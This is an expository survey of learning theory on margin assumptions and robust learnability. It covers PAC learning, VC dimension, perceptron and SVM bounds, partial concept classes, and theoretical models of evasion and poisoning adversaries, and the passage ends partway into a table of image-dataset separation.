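# Margin assumptions and robust learnability under adversarial data manipulation

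## What is a margin, and which adversaries does a learner face?

A classifier is a rule that gives each input a label, and its decision boundary is the surface where the label changes. A margin is the distance between that boundary and the data. A margin assumption requires this distance to be at least some positive number. Learning theorists first valued such assumptions because they can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. The same assumptions look useful against an adversary, someone who alters the inputs of a trained classifier or tampers with its training examples. If the boundary is far from the data, a small alteration should not move an input across it, and a few bad examples should not move the boundary far enough to matter. How far this reasoning holds depends on what the adversary may do and on what counts as learning.

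### Learning from examples

The usual framework is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. An unknown distribution D generates inputs x, and an unknown target function c assigns each input one of two labels. The learner receives m independent labelled examples and outputs a hypothesis h, whose error is the probability that h(x) ≠ c(x) on a fresh input from D. A learner PAC-learns a class of functions if, given enough examples, it reaches error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every distribution D and every target c in the class. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) explains why both tolerances are necessary. The ε allows for rare inputs that a finite sample will miss, and the δ allows for an unrepresentative sample. The number of examples a learner needs is its sample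 complexity, which is separate from its running time.

Sample complexity depends on how flexible the class is, and the standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, d. A class shatters a set of points if it contains a function for every possible labelling of them, and d is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, threshold functions on a line label everything to the right of some cut as positive. They shatter any single point but no pair, since no threshold makes the left point positive and the right one negative, so d = 1. For intervals on a line d = 2, and for linear classifiers with n input coordinates d = n + 1. A class is PAC learnable exactly when d is finite, and the necessary sample then grows in proportion to (d + log(1/δ))/ε. Learning a linear classifier on inputs with a million coordinates therefore needs on the order of a million examples even at a modest ε,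 unless some further assumption reduces that number.

All of this assumes the realizable setting, in which some hypothesis in the class has zero error. In the agnostic setting, the labels may be noisy or follow a rule outside the class, and the learner's error only has to be within ε of the lowest error any hypothesis in the class achieves. The required sample size then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

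A proper learner must output a member of the class, while an improper learner may output any predictor, such as a majority vote over three linear classifiers, which is usually not itself linear. In ordinary PAC learning, requiring the learner to be proper adds little to the sample size, because the learner can pick any hypothesis in the class that fits the sample. When an attacker perturbs test inputs, however, some classes can be learned only by an improper learner.

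### Margins and separation

A linear classifier with weight vector w and offset b outputs +1 when the inner product ⟨w, x⟩ is at least b, and −1 otherwise. Its boundary is the hyperplane ⟨w, x⟩ = b, and the distance from a point x to that hyperplane is |⟨w, x⟩ − b| / ‖w‖. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) defines the margin of a distribution as the largest γ for which some linear classifier labels all the data correctly and keeps every data point at least γ from its boundary.

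A margin γ means little without a scale, because doubling every coordinate doubles γ. The usual convention is therefore to rescale the data to fit in a ball of radius 1. A margin of 0.1 then corresponds to an empty slab of width 0.2 through a ball of diameter 2. The choice of distance also matters. Margins are normally Euclidean, but work on images often limits the largest change an attacker can make to any single coordinate (the ℓ∞ distance). Changing each of 10,000 coordinates by only 0.01 moves an input a Euclidean distance of 1, which is ten times the margin of 0.1.

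Some assumptions about distance don't involve a classifier. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call data r-separated if any two points of different classes lie at least 2r apart. A linear margin of γ implies γ-separation, since a straight line between two points of opposite classes must cross an empty slab of width 2γ. The converse is false, since two interleaved spirals can be r-separated even though no hyperplane divides them.

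Two spiral arms, one red and one blue, start on opposite sides of the centre of a disc of radius 1 and wind outward for two full turns. At angle t, which runs from π to 5π, the red arm is at distance t/(5π) from the centre, and the blue arm is the red one rotated by half a turn. (*On the Turnpike to Design of Deep Neural Nets* (2021) generates its test data from a formula of this kind, plus noise.) A straight line from the centre to the right meets blue at distance 0.2, red at 0.4, blue at 0.6, red at 0.8 and blue at 1. The arms are never closer than about 0.19, so the data are r-separated for r = 0.09.

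No linear classifier can label both spiral arms correctly. Along a straight path, ⟨w, x⟩ rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant, so a linear classifier changes its label at most once, but the correct label changes four times along this path. Because every linear classifier makes mistakes here, none has a margin. A curved boundary that winds midway between the arms can separate them with a margin, and Yang and colleagues plot such a classifier for a spiral dataset. This problem is an old benchmark for neural networks. According to *General Backpropagation Algorithm for Training Second-order Neural Networks* (2017), Wieland proposed it, and Lang and Witbrock found that a standard network failed on it until they added shortcut connections between layers.

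So the statement that data "have a margin" is incomplete until one names the hypotheses. With an arbitrary class in place of linear classifiers, and the attacker's reach in place of Euclidean distance, the margin condition becomes robust realizability: some hypothesis in the class labels every data point correctly and keeps that label under every allowed perturbation. (Statisticians also use "margin condition" for a limit on label noise near the boundary, which is a different assumption.)

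### Four adversaries

An attack at test time is called evasion, and an attack on the training data is called poisoning. The four adversaries below differ in what they may change, what they know when they change it, and what they want. In the table, S is the clean training sample of m examples, A is the learning algorithm, h is the hypothesis it outputs, and c is the target.

| Adversary | What it may change | Formal definition |
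|---|---|---|
| Test-time perturbation | the test input, after training | picks any z in U(x); succeeds if h(z) ≠ y, where y is the label of x |
| Malicious noise, rate η | training examples that chance selects | independently for each i, with probability η, replaces (xᵢ, yᵢ) by any pair it likes; wants h to have high error |
| Nasty noise, rate η | training examples of its own choice | sees all of S, picks a set of examples whose size follows the Binomial(m, η) distribution, replaces them by any pairs; wants h to have high error |
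| Clean-label poisoning | nothing already in S; it adds examples | given c, S and a test point x, adds a set T with every label equal to c; succeeds if A(S ∪ T)(x) ≠ c(x) |

In the first row, the attacker may replace x with any input in the perturbation set U(x). *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) requires only that U(x) is never empty. In practice, U(x) is often a ball of radius r around x, small enough that a person would not notice the change to an image. This attacker leaves the training sample alone and changes only the inputs the learner's predictor receives at test time.

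Malicious and nasty noise instead corrupt part of the training data and leave the test data untouched. Valiant proposed malicious noise in 1985, and Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz defined nasty noise in 2002. Both corrupt about a share η of the sample, but they differ in which examples the adversary can replace. Suppose a sample of 1,000 contains 50 examples close to the true boundary, and η is 5%. Malicious noise hits examples at random, so on average it removes two or three of those 50. A nasty adversary chooses which examples to replace and can use its roughly 50 replacements on those near the boundary, leaving the learner with almost no evidence about where the boundary runs. The uncorrupted examples are therefore still a random sample under malicious noise, but a nasty adversary can bias them through its choice of what to remove.

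In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare the two noise models for polynomial-time algorithms. If the learner must work for every distribution, the difference is small. Any class that is efficiently learnable under malicious noise at rate η is also efficiently learnable under nasty noise at the same rate, with an error larger by roughly η. If the distribution is fixed and known, the gap can be arbitrarily large under a standard cryptographic assumption. For example, there are classes that an efficient algorithm can learn to high accuracy under malicious noise at some constant rate, but no efficient algorithm reaches 51% accuracy under nasty noise at a hundredth of that rate. A margin assumption restricts the distribution without fixing it, so neither theorem applies to it as stated.

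Clean-label poisoning can make a learner misclassify individual test points, although it looks like the mildest of the four attacks. Every example the attacker adds is correctly labelled, and a learner that fits its data will still have low error overall. In *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) call a point attackable if some set of correctly labelled additions makes the learner misclassify it, and define the attackable rate as the probability that a random test point is attackable. The attacker may add any number of examples and choose them after seeing the test point.

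Their example shows that a learner can have small error and an attackable rate of 1. Let the class be intervals on [0, 1], let the target label everything negative, and let the learner mark as positive the longest interval that contains no negative example. With many training examples, every gap between neighbours is short, so the learner's error is small. But an attacker who wants a particular point misclassified can add correctly labelled negatives to all the other gaps until the gap around that point is the longest. If the distribution puts no probability on single points, the attackable rate is 1. A more cautious learner, which also fits the data perfectly but outputs the shortest interval consistent with the positive examples, has an attackable rate no higher than its error, which is about 1/m for m training examples, up to logarithmic factors. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*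 (2025) studies an attacker who also knows the test point but can replace up to a fraction η of the sample and use incorrect labels.

### Two meanings of robust error

For the attacker at test time, it remains to settle what counts as a mistake. The classifier receives z instead of x, and one can compare its answer with the label of the original input or with the true label of z itself. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, name the resulting errors "constant in the ball" and "exact in the ball":

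- constant in the ball: the probability, over x from D, that some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ c(x);
- exact in the ball: the probability, over x from D, that some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ c(z).

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call these the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions. They add a third, common in experimental work, under which an attack succeeds whenever the prediction changes, h(z) ≠ h(x), regardless of the true label.

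The two definitions can rank the same hypotheses in opposite order, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the target function is positive from 0 upward, all the data sit at 0.4, and the attacker can move an input by up to 0.5. The attacker can then reach −0.1, where the true label is negative. If error is measured against the label of the original input, the target function has error 1 and the hypothesis that labels everything positive has error 0. Measuring against the true label of the perturbed input reverses these errors. Gourdeau and colleagues give the starker example of parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, so under the first definition a parity function has robust error 1 with respect to itself.

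The disagreement disappears if the true labelling is constant on every perturbation set. Then c(z) = c(x) for every z in U(x), so the conditions h(z) ≠ c(x) and h(z) ≠ c(z) are equivalent and the two probabilities are equal. Diochnos and colleagues call this assumption "truth proximity". When U(x) is a ball of radius r, it holds if the target's boundary is more than r from all the data, meaning the target's margin exceeds the attacker's reach. The example doesn't meet this margin condition, since the target's boundary is 0.4 from the data and the attacker reaches 0.5. Separation alone doesn't guarantee truth proximity, because it constrains only the labels of points that the distribution can produce, not those of the points in between.

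The exact-in-the-ball error depends on the true labels of inputs that nobody has labelled, so a learner cannot compute it from its sample. It can also make learning impossible, whatever the learner does. Suppose the target is either "copy the first bit" or "copy the second bit", and the two bits agree in all the data. No sample distinguishes the two targets, but they disagree after a single flip, and any hypothesis is then wrong about one of them. If a coin toss decides which one is the target, every learner has an expected error of at least 1/2, however many examples it sees. Gourdeau and colleagues extend the argument to show that, against an attacker who flips one bit, only trivial classes are learnable in this sense from a polynomial number of examples for all distributions.

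The constant-in-the-ball error needs only h and the label of x, so it still makes sense in the agnostic setting, where there may be no target function. Parity shows its weakness, and *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that this version relies on a strong assumption about the distribution, such as a margin condition, or on stable functions in the class. That objection does not apply when a margin is given. Most theorems about margins use this version, and "robust error" without further qualification refers to it.

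Robust error in this sense also has two familiar parts. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) shows that, for perturbation sets that include x itself, an example is a robust mistake exactly when h mislabels x or U(x) crosses h's decision boundary. Zero robust error therefore means that h is accurate and keeps a margin, measured by U.

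### Existence, sample size and computation

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why trained classifiers are vulnerable to test-time attacks: no robust classifier exists, one exists but finding it takes too much data, the data suffice but the computation is intractable, or nobody has yet found the right algorithm. Each of the first three gives a question to ask of any margin assumption, and a favourable answer to one does not guarantee a favourable answer to the next.

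Whether a perfectly robust classifier exists depends only on the distribution and the perturbation sets. If two inputs of different classes have overlapping perturbation sets, no classifier can label every perturbation of both correctly.

A robust classifier may exist even when the available sample is too small to learn it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any dataset size there is a family of distributions where each has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy and an algorithm finds a linear classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy, but every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy. Hanneke and Shaeiri's *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that robust learning of a class with VC dimension d needs no more examples than ordinary PAC learning, up to a constant factor. The two results are compatible because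 Hanneke and Shaeiri fix the class before letting the sample grow, while the negative result fixes the sample size and then picks a family too rich for it. The robust classifiers of that family therefore cannot all belong to a class whose VC dimension is small compared with the sample.

Computation is a further obstacle. Bubeck and colleagues construct a task that a linear separator solves when robustness is not required, and for which a polynomial number of examples determines a robust classifier. Yet any algorithm that works through statistical queries, which are estimates of averages over the data, needs exponentially many queries to learn robustly. Most known learning algorithms are of this type. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) distinguishes two cases. A robust classifier that a computer can evaluate quickly may not exist, or such a classifier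 may exist but be hard to find.

When an adversary poisons the training data in the realizable setting, a good classifier still exists, because the target classifies honest test inputs perfectly whatever happens to the training data. For clean-label attacks, the main difficulty is sample size, since a learner may need many more examples to make its attackable rate small than to make its error small. For malicious and nasty noise, the main difficulty is computation. Blanc and colleagues point out that, for every class of finite VC dimension, a learner with unlimited time can bring the error down to a constant multiple of the noise rate η under either kind of noise by choosing the hypothesis that agrees with the most examples.

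## Why does a margin make a class of hypotheses learnable?

When classes are separated by a margin, the number of examples needed to learn a linear classifier depends on the ratio between the radius of the data and the margin, rather than on the number of coordinates. This holds for ordinary learning without an adversary, and the earliest proof is for the perceptron, one of the oldest learning algorithms.

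### The perceptron's mistake bound

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, learns a linear classifier by correcting its mistakes. It keeps a weight vector w, which starts at zero, and predicts the label of each input x from the sign of ⟨w, x⟩. It changes w only when the prediction is wrong or ⟨w, x⟩ is zero. In those cases it adds yx to w, where y is the correct label, +1 or −1.

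Suppose every input lies within distance R of the origin, and some unit vector w* classifies all the data with margin γ, so that y⟨w*, x⟩ ≥ γ for every example. Then the perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, however long the sequence of examples and whatever their order. *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (2013) credits this theorem to Novikoff in 1962 and considers it probably one of the first results based on the notion of a margin. The proof follows two quantities as the mistakes accumulate:

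- Each mistake increases ⟨w, w*⟩ by y⟨x, w*⟩, which is at least γ. After T mistakes, ⟨w, w*⟩ ≥ Tγ.
- Each mistake changes ‖w‖² by 2y⟨w, x⟩ + ‖x‖². The first term is zero or negative, because the prediction was wrong, so the increase is at most R². After T mistakes, ‖w‖ ≤ R√T.

Because w* has length 1, ⟨w, w*⟩ cannot exceed ‖w‖. Hence Tγ ≤ R√T, which rearranges to T ≤ (R/γ)².

For R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the bound is 100 mistakes. After 100 mistakes, ⟨w, w*⟩ would be at least 10 and the length of w at most 10, so w would point exactly along w*. After a 101st mistake, the inner product would be at least 10.1 and the length of w at most 10.05, which is impossible because w* is a unit vector.

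This version assumes that the separating hyperplane passes through the origin. For data in a ball of radius 1, giving every input an extra coordinate equal to 1 removes the assumption and weakens the bound to 4/γ² at worst.

A limit on mistakes also limits the error on new data. On a fixed sample, the perceptron can cycle through the examples until it classifies them all correctly. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that the mistake bound limits the number of passes this takes, since every pass but the last contains a mistake. If the algorithm instead makes a single pass over m random examples, the current w at each step does not depend on the next example, so the probability that it misclassifies that example equals its true error. In the example above, these errors add up to at most 100 on average, so the classifier from a randomly chosen step has an expected error of at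 most 100/m. With 10,000 examples, that is at most 1%, however many coordinates the inputs have.

### Shattering with a margin

The mistake bound applies to one algorithm, but a second argument applies to the whole class. It limits how many points linear classifiers can shatter if they must keep a margin of γ for every labeling of those points.

Take k points x₁, …, x_k in the ball of radius 1. Suppose that for every choice of signs s₁, …, s_k some unit vector w satisfies sᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ ≥ γ for all i. Adding these k inequalities gives ⟨w, Σ sᵢxᵢ⟩ ≥ kγ. Since w has length 1, the signed sum Σ sᵢxᵢ has length at least kγ, whatever the signs.

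A typical signed sum is much shorter than that, because its terms partly cancel. Its squared length is the sum of the k terms ‖xᵢ‖² and the cross terms sᵢsⱼ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩. Over all 2ᵏ choices of signs, each cross term averages to zero, because sᵢsⱼ is +1 for half of the choices and −1 for the other half. The average squared length is therefore Σ‖xᵢ‖², which is at most k. At least one choice of signs gives a squared length no greater than this average, so k²γ² ≤ k, and k ≤ 1/γ².

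With γ = 0.1, linear classifiers through the origin can shatter at most 100 points with a margin. *A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) shows that the bound is tight when the space has enough dimensions. For example, let w be 0.1 times the sum of 100 perpendicular unit vectors, each multiplied by its desired sign. Then w has length 1 and gives each vector that sign with a margin of exactly 0.1.

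Ivanov, Jung and Naszódi (2026), in *The VC dimension of partial concept classes via Radon's theorem*, extend the argument to hyperplanes that miss the origin. They pair up the points and give the two points in each pair opposite signs, so the offset cancels from the sum. Their bound is 8/δ² + 2, where δ is the full width of the empty strip. Since δ = 2γ, the bound is 2/γ² + 2, or 202 points for γ = 0.1.

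The cancellation depends on Euclidean geometry. Suppose instead that every coordinate lies between −1 and 1 and that margins are measured in the ℓ∞ distance. With 2ᵏ coordinates, one can choose k points so that each coordinate gives them a different labelling. A classifier that uses a single coordinate then realizes each labelling with margin 1, the largest possible. A million coordinates are enough to shatter 19 points this way. The averaging argument still gives an upper bound of 2 ln(2n)/γ² on the number of shattered points for n coordinates, but this bound grows logarithmically with the dimension. Ivanov and colleagues cite a theorem of Gurvits showing that linear classifiers are learnable at every margin, regardless of dimension, for exactly those norms under which random signed sums reliably cancel.

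### The maximum-margin classifier

A support vector machine (SVM), in its basic form, outputs the linear classifier with the largest margin on the training sample. Vapnik and Chervonenkis bounded its expected error in 1974. *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020) states their upper bound on the expected error after m examples as the expected value of (r/γ)²/(m + 1), where r and γ are the radius and margin of a sample of m + 1 examples.

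The proof treats the test point as one more example. Each of the m + 1 points was equally likely to be the test point, so the expected error equals the expected share of points that the SVM misclassifies when it trains on the other m. The SVM's weight vector is a weighted sum of training points, and in the usual scaling the weights add up to 1/γ². For hyperplanes through the origin, leaving out a point can cause a mistake on it only if its weight was at least 1/r², and at most (r/γ)² points can have a weight that large.

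With r = 1 and γ = 0.1, about 10,000 examples again suffice for an expected error of 1%. For a million coordinates, the general VC bound requires on the order of 100 million examples to reach the same accuracy.

An expected error does not measure how often an unlucky sample produces a bad classifier. Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor proved in 1999 that, with high probability, every linear classifier with margin γ on the whole sample has true error at most a constant times ln²(m)/(γ²m), plus a term for the confidence level. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) reduces the main term to ln(eγ²m)/(γ²m), which matches a known lower bound. For a million examples and γ = 0.1, this lowers the term from 0.019 to 0.001, ignoring constants. The 2025 theorem also covers classifiers that have the margin on only part of the sample. The bound then adds the fraction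 of points that fall short of the margin and a further term that grows with that fraction.

The remaining logarithmic factor comes from requiring the bound to hold for all large-margin classifiers at once. *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* proves a high-probability bound without this factor for the SVM alone. None of these bounds requires knowing the margin in advance, because the learner can measure it on the sample. They do assume that nobody has tampered with the sample, and the dependence on input dimension returns when an adversary adds correctly labelled examples.

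### Labels only outside the margin

These results are hard to reconcile with ordinary PAC theory. A margin assumption leaves every linear classifier in the class, because each has a large margin on some data. The class therefore still has VC dimension n + 1 for data with n coordinates, and a learner that ignores the margin can still fail.

Consider a million points with arbitrary labels yᵢ = ±1. Point i has the value 0.1yᵢ in a coordinate shared by all the points, about 0.995 in a private coordinate, and zero elsewhere. A classifier that uses only the shared coordinate labels every point correctly, with margin 0.1. But after seeing 10,000 examples, a learner could put weight yᵢ on the private coordinate of each example and a tiny negative weight on the shared one. This classifier fits the sample perfectly but mislabels every other point. Its margin on the sample is only about 0.01. The SVM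 maximizes the margin on the sample, so it puts positive weight on the shared coordinate and labels all million points correctly.

Ordinary PAC learning relies on uniform convergence: on a large enough sample, the observed error of every hypothesis in the class is close to its true error. A learner can then safely output any hypothesis that fits the sample. Here uniform convergence fails for the linear classifiers, even though the task is easy.

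Partial concept classes model such tasks. Long studied them in 2001, and Alon and colleagues developed a PAC theory for them in 2021. A partial concept assigns each input 0, 1 or a star (undefined). For linear classifiers with margin γ, the inputs within γ of the hyperplane get a star. The data must come from a distribution that some concept in the class labels without stars, and a set counts as shattered only if the class produces every labelling of it by 0s and 1s. With these definitions, the bound of 1/γ² is the VC dimension of the partial class.

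Alon and colleagues prove that a partial class, like an ordinary class, is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and that the same equivalence holds for agnostic learning. *Margin in Abstract Spaces* (Ashlagi, Livni and colleagues, 2026) combines earlier results to show that the optimal number of examples is proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε, as for ordinary classes, where d is the VC dimension of the partial class. For linear classifiers through the origin with margin γ, d is about 1/γ² when there are enough coordinates.

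The algorithm behind the theorem returns to the whole training set to label each test point, as a nearest-neighbour method does, instead of computing a hypothesis once. Alon and colleagues show that an algorithm of this kind is unavoidable in general. Their simplest example has n points, and each concept labels half of them 0 and leaves the rest undefined. Predicting 0 everywhere is always correct. But a proper learner, which must output a concept from the class, has to guess which half is defined, because an undefined label counts as a mistake. It therefore needs a number of examples proportional to n, even though the class has VC dimension zero.

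The learner can avoid the failure in this example by using a better class, the one containing only the function that is 0 everywhere. A stronger theorem shows that this remedy does not always work. There is a partial class of VC dimension 1 such that, whatever total class the learner chooses, some rule that minimizes training error over it fails to learn the partial class.

The agnostic half of the theory has a short proof. In *Realizable Learning is All You Need*, Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2023) take any learner that works on clean data, run it on one sample under every labelling the class allows, and keep the output that makes the fewest mistakes on fresh labelled examples. One of the labellings agrees with the best hypothesis in the class, so one of the outputs is nearly as good as that hypothesis. A version of the method covers partial classes, and therefore margins that hold for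 most but not all of the data. The method can require a lot of computation, because the number of labellings can grow exponentially with the sample size.

### Can the stars be filled in?

We cannot always avoid partial concepts by replacing every star with a 0 or a 1 and applying ordinary theory to the completed class. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour asked in 2019, in work on adversarially robust learning, whether this can be done without greatly increasing the VC dimension. Alon and colleagues showed that it cannot always be done, by giving a partial class of VC dimension 1 whose every completion has infinite VC dimension. *Online Learning and Disambiguations of Partial Concept Classes* (Cheung, Hatami and colleagues, 2023) strengthened the result with a partial class that has no learnable completion, even though a learner can make at most two mistakes on any sequence of examples.

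Both constructions come from graph theory and do not resemble a margin condition, so linear classifiers might have been an exception. *Borsuk-Ulam and Replicable Learning of Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Blondal, Hatami and colleagues, 2025) showed that, for margin classifiers on n coordinates, the number of mistakes a learner must allow for on a completed class grows at least as fast as √(log n). By contrast, the perceptron's mistake bound for the partial class is 1/γ² in any dimension. The paper left open whether the VC dimension of a completion could stay bounded.

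*Ramsey Obstructions to Disambiguation* (Bourneuf, Kiladjian and Thomassé, 2026) proves that for any fixed margin below 1 and any number k, every completion of the partial class defined by that margin has VC dimension at least k once the input dimension is large enough. For example, with a margin of γ = 0.9 on the unit sphere, the partial class cannot shatter two points, since 1/γ² is about 1.2, but the VC dimension of its completions still grows without limit as the input dimension increases.

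The proof treats a completion as a colouring of pairs, each with a classifier and an input. The margin fixes one colour for pairs that point in nearly the same direction and the other colour for pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Pairs in between can take either colour. Ramsey theory, which finds regular patterns inside any colouring of a large enough structure, yields a region where the colour depends only on certain distances. The colour has to change somewhere between the two fixed extremes, and varying many coordinates independently around that change produces a large shattered set.

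Dimension-free learning therefore depends on leaving some labels undefined. Theorems about total classes of finite VC dimension, including those about robust learning, do not automatically extend to large-margin linear classifiers, because no total class of bounded VC dimension contains these classifiers in every dimension.

### Margins without linear structure

A gap between the classes, which is all r-separation requires, helps a learner far less than a linear margin does. Points that are all at least 2r apart remain r-separated however one labels them, so r-separated labellings shatter any such set. As Alon and colleagues show, the VC dimension is exactly the largest number of such points that fit in the ball, which grows exponentially with the input dimension. With 2r = 0.2 and ten coordinates, it is at least 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million. Linear classifiers on ten coordinates shatter at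 most 11 points even without a margin.

Ashlagi and colleagues ask how much structure a margin needs, starting with metric spaces, where the only structure is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Each of their simplest concepts labels points within distance r of a centre positive and points beyond distance R negative, and leaves those in between undefined. If R is more than 3r, this class is learnable in every metric space, because it cannot shatter even two points. A concept can label both points positive only if they lie within 2r of each other, and can label one positive and the other negative only if they are more than R − r apart, which is more than 2r.

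Below that threshold, whether the class is learnable depends on the space. The paper constructs a space with infinitely many points aₙ and a further point b for every finite set of them. The distance from b is r to the points in its set and R to the other aₙ. All remaining distances are (r + R)/2. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality as long as R is at most 3r, and the concepts centred at the points b can then pick out any finite set of the aₙ. For R below 3r, the class on this space is therefore unlearnable from any number of examples.

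A similar threshold holds for a richer class, the weighted sums of distance functions in which the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. This class includes an analogue of the half-space, since half the difference between the distances to two centres is negative for points nearer one centre and positive for points nearer the other. A margin above 1/3 makes the class learnable in every space of diameter 1, but for any margin below 1/3 it is unlearnable in some such space.

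Small margins suffice in spaces that are totally bounded, meaning that finitely many balls of any given radius cover them. In such a space, even the class of all functions whose values at any two points differ by no more than the distance between them is learnable, and a margin of r for these functions amounts to r-separation. Ashlagi and colleagues prove that total boundedness is also necessary for learning this large class at every margin. The unit ball of an infinite-dimensional Euclidean space is not totally bounded, yet linear classifiers are learnable there at every margin. Their learnability comes from the cancellation in signed sums and cannot be explained by the triangle inequality.

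Not every learnable margin problem reduces to a linear one. In any normed space where linear classification with a margin is learnable, the number of shattered points grows at most polynomially in 1/γ. Ashlagi and colleagues give a class that is learnable at every margin but shatters about e^(1/γ) points, or 22,000 at γ = 0.1, so no mapping into such a space can represent it, even with a constant factor of distortion.

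### Accuracy without a repeatable answer

The sample size needed for large-margin linear classification does not depend on the input dimension, but at least one other property of the learner does. If two laboratories draw separate samples from the same distribution and run the same algorithm, both can expect an accurate classifier, but they may not get the same one. List replicability measures how much the outputs can vary. A learner has list size L if, for every distribution satisfying the margin assumption, there are L accurate hypotheses such that the learner's output is almost certainly one of them.

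Blondal and colleagues (2025) prove that the smallest possible list size for margin classifiers on n coordinates lies between n/2 + 1 and n. Blondal, Hatami and colleagues (2026), in *Tight list replicability bounds via a novel sphere covering theorem*, find the exact value for most margins. The smallest size is n for every margin γ below 1/√2 (about 0.71), provided the required error is small enough. It falls to n/2 + 1, rounded up, for margins sufficiently close to 1. A learner that must output a linear classifier needs a list of size n at any margin.

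The lower bounds come from topology. Each unit vector w defines a learning task, and these vectors form a sphere. Each hypothesis has a region on the sphere, made up of the tasks where it is accurate and the algorithm outputs it with noticeable probability. These regions cover the sphere. No region contains both w and −w, because the two tasks have opposite labels and no hypothesis is accurate on both. The 2025 paper uses a theorem that in any such cover, at least n/2 + 1 regions share a point. On the task at that point, the algorithm must spread its output over at least that many hypotheses. The 2026 paper proves that if each region fits inside an open half of the sphere, at least n of them overlap.

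With a million coordinates and a margin of 0.1, about 10,000 examples give 1% error, but at high enough accuracy no learner can confine its output to fewer than a million hypotheses. This cannot happen for total classes, where a finite worst-case number of mistakes guarantees a finite list. Other forms of stability are possible without any dependence on dimension. Blondal and colleagues list differentially private learning, which limits the influence of any single training example, and a weaker kind of replicability in which the two laboratories share a random seed and can therefore obtain the same classifier with high probability.

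### The margin condition that concerns noise

Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov introduced the statisticians' margin condition, which concerns label noise, in 1999. Let p(x) be the probability that an input x has the positive label. The best possible classifier predicts positive where p(x) exceeds 1/2, and its task is hardest where p(x) is close to 1/2. The condition limits how often that happens. For some constants C > 0 and α ≥ 0, and for every t > 0,

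P(|p(X) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ C·t^α.

A larger α means fewer inputs with nearly random labels. When α = 0 the condition allows everything.

The margin condition speeds up learning from noisy labels. Suppose a class of finite VC dimension contains the best classifier. Without the condition, the learner's excess error over that classifier shrinks like m^(−1/2) in the number of examples m. Under the condition with exponent α, it shrinks like m^(−(1+α)/(2+α)), up to logarithmic factors. For 10,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the excess error is 0.01 at α = 0 and about 0.002 at α = 1, and it approaches 0.0001 as α grows.

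The rate improves because the condition prevents a classifier with small excess error from disagreeing with the best one on many inputs. If its excess error is E, the two disagree on at most about E^(α/(1+α)) of inputs. Only those inputs affect the comparison between the classifiers, so the random error in comparing them on m examples is about the square root of E^(α/(1+α))/m. Setting this equal to E and solving for E gives the rate above.

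The noise condition does not keep data away from the boundary. For example, if inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and labels are always positive from 1/2 upward and negative below, then p(x), the probability of a positive label at x, is always 0 or 1. So |p(x) − 1/2| is always 1/2, and the condition holds for every α. But the data come arbitrarily close to the boundary, and an attacker who can move inputs by 0.05 can push a tenth of them onto or across it. Conversely, two clusters of inputs can lie far apart even when the labels in each are almost random. Low noise implies distance from the boundary only if we also assume that p changes slowly with x, because inputs with clear labels must then lie some distance from where p equals 1/2.

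## When the classes are well separated, is there a classifier that is both accurate and robust?

If any two points of different classes lie at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that makes no errors and resists every perturbation smaller than r. Yang and colleagues prove this for any number of classes, any input dimension and any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The theorem establishes only that the classifier exists, not how many examples a learner would need to find one. The classifier in the proof depends on where every possible input of each class lies.

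### A classifier built from distances

For two classes, let d₊(x) be the distance from x to the nearest point of the positive class, and d₋(x) the distance to the nearest point of the negative class. The classifier predicts the sign of

f(x) = (d₋(x) − d₊(x)) / 2r,

so every input gets the label of the nearer class. The proof needs two properties of f:

- On the data, f is at least 1 in absolute value. A positive point has d₊ = 0 and d₋ ≥ 2r, so f ≥ 1. By the same reasoning, f ≤ −1 at every negative point.
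- Moving an input by a distance s changes f by at most s/r. The triangle inequality limits the change in each of the two distances to s, so their difference changes by at most 2s, which f divides by 2r. In the usual terminology, f is Lipschitz with constant 1/r.

An attacker who moves a positive point by less than r therefore lowers f by less than 1, so f stays positive. A move of exactly r can create a tie if the classes are exactly 2r apart, because the midpoint between them is equally far from both. With more than two classes, the classifier picks the nearest class and the same argument applies.

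Separation is also necessary when perturbations are measured in Euclidean distance or any other norm, because the perturbation sets of two points less than 2r apart both contain the midpoint between them.

### How far apart are real images?

Yang and colleagues measured the separation of four image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), SVHN (house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs in nine broad classes). They scaled pixel values to between 0 and 1 and used the ℓ∞ distance, the largest difference in any single value. A robust classifier can exist only if the gap between classes exceeds twice the attack radius.

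| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Gap needed | Smallest gap within the training set | Smallest gap between test and training images |
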